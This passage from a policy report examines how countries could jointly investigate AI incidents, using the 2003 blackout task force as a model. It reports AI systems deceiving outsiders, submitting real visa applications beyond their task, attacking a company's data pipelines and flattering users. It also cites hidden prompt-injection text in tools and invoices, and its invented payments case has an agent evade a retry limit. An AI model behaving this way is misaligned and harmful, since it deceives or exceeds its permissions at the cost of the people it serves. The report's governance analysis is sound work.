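METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic that covers the company's own incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent. This gives METR good access, but only on terms the company has accepted.

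### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents.

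California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. New York's RAISE Act, in its final amended form, adopts the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues give these deadlines:

| Law | Event | Time to report |
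|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The July 2026 incident would probably not have met either definition even if it had happened within both laws' reach. The institute found no harm, so nothing on the EU's list had occurred. One clause of California's law does not require harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and Mythos 5 had deceived a maintainer and other outsiders. The public knows about the case because the institute chose to disclose it.

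A company also has to learn of an incident before it can report it. Sidhu and her co-authors cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

Article 73 protects some evidence. Until the provider of a high-risk system has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article also requires the provider to investigate the incident, so the company whose product may be at fault does the first investigation.

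### When to involve other countries

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The first two rule out events that AI did not help to cause and those that existing rules exclude, such as military events. Under the third, some events count immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control.

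The fourth criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, so that many small harms can be counted together. The fifth is the type and severity of harm. The sixth is whether containing the incident requires international coordination, and the seventh is whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The last covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. When the criteria were tried on ten incidents, five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign, and two led to an alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

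The July incident would probably have triggered an alert as a near miss. It would have been escalated if someone had judged that Mythos 5 was out of its developer's control, but the criteria leave that judgment open to argument. Anthropic was not running the model, and the institute took up to three days to find out but then stopped it easily. In the paper's own trial, a case of an autonomous agent pursuing a misaligned strategy produced only an alert.

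The fourth criterion might also apply, since Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents in 2026 involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Investigators would first have to establish that the incidents shared a root cause, using evidence that several competing companies hold.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that criteria are of little use if nobody has the data to apply them. They also found that existing laws mostly assess incidents one at a time, so psychological harm spread over millions of conversations might never trigger a report. Such harm has no clear beginning, and no single conversation looks serious enough.

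### Who could run a joint investigation

The European Union comes closest to having a system for jointly investigating cross-border AI incidents. Article 74 of the AI Act allows national authorities and the European Commission to carry out joint investigations into high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more member states. The Commission can also demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. These powers apply to American companies that sell in the EU, but they serve to enforce EU law and do not create an inquiry in which Britain or the United States would be an equal partner.

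Under the American state laws, reports go to state officials, and the laws do not set up joint inquiries with other countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common format for reporting AI incidents and monitors news coverage of them, but it does not investigate them.

Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members include Britain, Canada and the United States. They have tested models together, so they have some of the skills an investigation would need. But the network cannot compel a company to hand over logs or training records, and its founding statement gave it no role in investigating incidents.

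## Would a task force of this kind suit AI incidents?

Much of the 2003 design would suit an AI incident affecting two friendly countries, provided they had prepared for it. AI investigators would also need joint leadership, shared records and a separate group to look for malice. But the two governments created the Task Force only after the blackout, and none of its groups was assigned to explain why a working machine had done harm. Rival states could probably share little beyond some of the technical work.

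### The 2003 features, tested on AI

A separate group for malice would still be useful, because someone has to check whether a person directed the harm. But its members could spend weeks looking for a culprit who does not exist. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. An official who saw only the applications might have suspected fraud, but police would not have found anyone who wanted a visa. Engineers would have found that a page did not load, which hardly explains why the model submitted applications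 to the real site.

The liaison team, which looked for malice behind each root cause, would matter even more than in 2003. For an AI agent, the engineers could list the places where someone might have changed its behaviour, such as the training data, the surrounding software and the tools. Ezell and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking tool can have instructions hidden in its description, which the agent reads to learn how to use the tool.

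Root cause analysis is harder with AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and it became excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. The 2003 test of whether a failure could have happened without a given condition can miss combined causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three changes each add 4 points of flattery and that users notice a problem at 8. Removing any one change still leaves 8 points, so none of the three would count as a cause under the test. Investigators would have to test versions of the model with different combinations of changes removed, and only the developer could make most of those versions.

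Appointing a co-chair from each country would work well if only two were involved, but a widely used model might do harm in dozens. In aviation, the country where the aircraft crashed usually leads the investigation. An AI incident may have no single location, since a model can run in one country's data centre for a customer in another and move money in a third. The developer's country and the one with the most victims could perhaps lead on behalf of the rest.

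AI investigators would badly need a shared store of evidence, but they would have trouble creating one. NERC could hold the records in 2003 because power companies in both countries already dealt with it, and no AI organisation is in that position. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. It notes that contracts typically keep developers and the companies that use their models from seeing each other's data, so neither side can tell whether a problem began in the original model, in later training or in the way the customer connected it. Investigators with both sets of records might be able to tell. They should not put the model itself in the store, because thieves would want its weights. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators work with it on the developer's premises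 or through a specially built connection.

As in 2003, a single public report would keep the two governments from offering different explanations, but it could also hide disagreement. After the July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published separate accounts, so readers could see that they differed over why newer models behaved better. A negotiated report might have left out that difference. The Task Force's nuclear chapter gave each country's findings separately, and an AI report could do the same wherever the two sides disagreed. The report would have to omit the exact wording of any text that had hijacked an AI agent, since other people could reuse it.

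A task force for AI incidents should be set up before an incident occurs. In 2003 the working groups had no members until 13 days after the blackout. The burnt trees in Ohio were evidence that could last that long, but digital records may not. If an AI company deletes records after 30 days, a 13-day delay would use up more than two-fifths of the time available to save them. If nobody noticed the incident at first, all of that time could pass.

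### The case for a joint inquiry

Under the 2003 arrangement, people cleared for intelligence work could follow a suspicion without delaying the engineers, and the engineers could publish without waiting for an agency to declassify anything. The Task Force released its timeline after 29 days, while the search for an attacker continued. In an AI case, the security group could ask the technical group to examine one account's activity over a particular weekend without explaining why. American and Canadian agencies would find this easier than most because they already exchange intelligence routinely.

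Joint leadership also makes it harder for either government to protect its own side. The developer's country may not want to damage an important company, and the victims' country may be too ready to blame a foreign one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, says that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate from one another, and that without this separation operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. A joint inquiry only partly solves this problem, because both governments may depend on the same developer and hope for the same answer.

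Two countries can also combine their legal powers. If an American company develops an AI agent and a Canadian company runs it, each government can use whatever powers it has over the company in its own territory. Either government would find it harder to investigate both companies alone.

At present, the companies involved in an AI incident often investigate it themselves. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI would continue to review the incident with Hugging Face and share findings.

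The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, Zaheed Kara writes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Little had changed by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided what, when and how to report.

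### Objections and replies

In 2003 many companies held evidence, and investigators could check one company's clocks against another's. An AI model's behaviour may be explained only by training records that its developer alone holds, so outsiders could not tell if something was missing. This is a strong objection to using a task force to investigate training, but a weaker one to using it to investigate the incident itself. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers. Investigators could compare the AI developer's account of what the agent did with those companies' records.

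Investigators could also check that the developer had given them the right model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they could enter the logged inputs and calculate how probable the logged output was. A true copy with the same settings should give that output a fairly high probability, usually higher than a substantially altered version would. As a simpler safeguard, the developer could record a cryptographic hash of the model on the day of the incident. This short code changes if anyone alters the file.

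Most countries could not compel a foreign developer to cooperate. If the victims were in Kenya and the developer in California, Kenyan investigators would have to ask for its help. Hydro One cooperated voluntarily in 2003, but it had lost power itself. A developer expecting lawsuits would be less willing. Treaties on legal assistance mostly concern crimes, and requests under them can take months. The best solution is for the developer's own government to order it to cooperate on the other country's behalf, but that government may well refuse unless it has promised to do so beforehand.

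Rival states will not share intelligence under any committee structure. Chatham House (2026), a London institute for international affairs, describes the United States and China as competing for technological supremacy and thinks limited coordination is possible only in narrow areas. The technical group does not need intelligence, though, so rivals might at most exchange some logs while each looked for culprits alone.

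Even between allies, the speed of a joint investigation is a problem. The Task Force took three months to explain the blackout. In that time, an AI developer might alter or replace the model, and customers would then be using one that the inquiry had never examined. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that organisations reportedly take eight months on average to identify and contain a data breach. It warns that AI could make attacks faster and more ambiguous when investigators already struggle to keep up.

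Investigators can rerun a preserved AI model, which they cannot do with a power grid. They can also do many reruns at once, which matters if the behaviour is rare. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, 25 reruns have only about a 2.5% chance of showing it, and investigators would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. They would still have to simulate the websites, people and other agents that the original agent had dealt with, and a poor simulation could produce the wrong result no matter how many times they ran it.

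### Who has proposed an investigation body?

Several people have called for AI incident investigators, most of them with a national body in mind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in September 2026 that some accidents were unavoidable with new technology. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he named two American agencies as models: the Federal Aviation Administration, a regulator, and the National Transportation Safety Board.

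In February Altman had said that the world urgently needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA mainly checks that countries keep their nuclear commitments, while the safety board investigates accidents. A commentary in Just Security supported the goal but warned against waiting a decade for countries to ratify such a body.

Kara's proposals are more detailed. They would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during a developer's training, testing or internal use of a model. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so. Kara writes about the rules of American states and the EU, and none of the brief's seven recommendations is for a joint international inquiry. Chatzipanagiotis, cited in *Beyond Training*, also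 wants independent investigation authorities in the EU, and would separate the reporting of an incident from liability for it.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would give government a larger role. AI companies would decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency of any that occur. The agency would contain the incident and then strengthen the country's defences. The paper draws on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological agents. The same agency would handle the emergency and draw the lessons from it, which is a little like NERC examining its own rules in 2003.

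*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 members of both American parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. Lawfare's article cites a precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the United States established in 2022. It brought together federal agencies and private companies, and its cases included the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud by hackers backed by the Chinese state. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members during another inquiry. Dismissing them might have been harder if a foreign government had supplied half the members.

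Other American plans concern what happens before an investigation:

- In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the office of Nathaniel Moran, a Texas congressman, announced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce.
- The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents the next day.
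- A new caucus in the House of Representatives plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers on AI security incidents, as Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported.
- Utah has a framework under which companies in its AI testing programme would pledge to publish the findings of investigations, according to StateScoop.

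To address the cross-border problem, Chatham House suggests that governments draft crisis frameworks now and leave the difficult questions of enforcement and sovereignty until they approve them. International organisations could prepare procedures without waiting for states to agree. The UN's office for digital technology could do this for cross-border AI incidents, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for compatible investigation procedures across borders and event records that other countries can use, without requiring identical laws.

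The proposals by Kara and Chatzipanagiotis would make investigators more independent than the Task Force was, and Kara's would also give them better evidence. But neither Kara's recommendations nor the three phases of the 2025 incident regime include a separate group to investigate malice. A national board that suspected a foreign attacker would also lack the Task Force's main political advantage, a partner government that had seen the evidence.

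### A hypothetical case: payments fail in both countries

The following case is invented. An American developer sells access to an AI agent, and a Canadian firm uses it to clear failed payments for banks in both countries. The firm allows the agent to retry each payment twice. One Friday morning, a fault in the firm's software reports many successful payments as failed. The agent retries them, reaches the limit and gets around it by entering the same payments as new ones. By noon people in both countries have paid their rent three or four times, and banks are freezing accounts.

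On the first day nobody knows the cause. The banks see a flood of payments from an agent with valid credentials. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reported that several real American banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent is rogue or working for a customer. The firm switches the agent off, which stops the harm but could erase its working memory if nobody saves a copy.

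The developer may have no duty to report the incident under California's law. According to Gomez and colleagues, that law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. EU rules for financial companies have much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, but they do not apply here. The president and the prime minister learn of the failure from the news and, as in 2003, order a joint inquiry the next day.

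In the second week, the governments are still choosing the working groups' members. The firm has repaired its software and wants to reopen, and the developer has updated the model. The firm says the agent ignored a clear limit, while the developer says the firm's software gave the agent false information. Security officials have two leads. An employee had widened the agent's permissions two days earlier, and an invoice contained hidden text telling AI agents to pay it first. It turns out the employee widened the permissions to clear a backlog before a holiday. The invoice is harder to dismiss, because the hidden text might also have changed how the agent handled other payments.

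By the third month, the result depends on whether anyone kept the old model. If someone did, investigators can rerun the morning's events with and without the software fault and the hidden text, running each version 1,000 times.

| Software fault | Hidden text | Runs in which the agent evaded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 312 |
| Yes | No | 305 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 3 |

The hidden text makes no clear difference, since a gap of seven runs could easily be chance, so the security group can set the invoice aside. The software fault makes a very large difference, but the agent still respected the limit in more than two-thirds of the runs with the fault. Both the fault and the model's tendency to evade limits contributed to the failure.

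An inquiry with only an engineering group and a security group might have correctly reported a software fault and no attacker, but the developer's other customers would not have learned that the agent might evade their limits too. If the developer had not kept the old model, investigators could have learned from the logs what the agent did, but probably not whether the invoice had influenced it.

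### The same case between rivals

Suppose instead that the developer is Chinese, an American firm runs the agent, and the payments fail in both countries. On the first day, officials on each side have to consider whether the other may have attacked them, and no joint inquiry follows. In the second week, American investigators ask for the training records. The Chinese government refuses because it suspects they want to learn how the developer builds its models. Neither side will reveal what its intelligence agencies know.

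The Americans could still rerun the model without permission if the developer had published the model's weights. They might get the same results as in the table, but they could not tell from these whether someone had deliberately trained the agent to evade limits. By the third month each country has its own report, which persuades few people in the other.

Chatham House thinks rivals can cooperate in narrow areas, and payments might still be one of them, because neither country wants such a failure to spread. China and the United States both belong to the Financial Stability Board. Their central banks could use it to exchange the times of the payments and the version of the model, and to warn other countries about the fault. Investigators from a country that both accepted could lead the technical work, as an Austrian and a Hungarian led the European inquiry into the Iberian blackout.

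### Changes that would help

A group for model behaviour could take the place of the Nuclear Working Group. It would do the reruns and ask whether the agent would have done the same if nobody had wanted it to. Government AI safety institutes could supply many of its members. According to The Future Society's summary, these institutes have more technical expertise than the regulators but no enforcement powers, and enforcing rules would undermine the relationships that give them voluntary access to models. They should therefore do the testing and let another agency issue the orders. The developer's engineers would have to help, as General Electric's did with the alarm bug, but they should not be members.

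On the first day, that other agency should order everyone involved to preserve evidence, including the logs and everything investigators need to rerun the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation requires it. Companies could set a longer default where an incident would be more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can use someone's accounts to buy things. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping records of who approved changes, which in the payments case could have cleared the employee within hours. Longer storage puts more private information at risk, and customers who have arranged for the developer to store nothing would probably object.

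Two of Kara's other proposals would also help. More reliable attribution of agents would let a bank find out whose agent was making the payments, and a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements could encourage companies to report early and candidly. Such protection should probably cover what a company discloses but not the negligence that led to the incident, because otherwise a company could avoid a penalty by confessing quickly.

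An agreement made in advance would settle who leads, what triggers an inquiry and which agency in each country issues the preservation order. It could also require a public account of the facts within a month, as the Task Force provided. But the United States and Canada never made the agreement on blackouts that Recommendation 14 called for, even though they share a grid, so an agreement on AI may be no easier to reach.

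A smaller agreement might have a better chance. Two or three countries that already exchange intelligence could begin by promising only to preserve evidence and share technical records. They would also need to practise. According to The Future Society's summary, aviation and nuclear power have compulsory emergency exercises, while many organisations have never tested their plans for an AI incident. The first exercise could use a scenario like the payments case.
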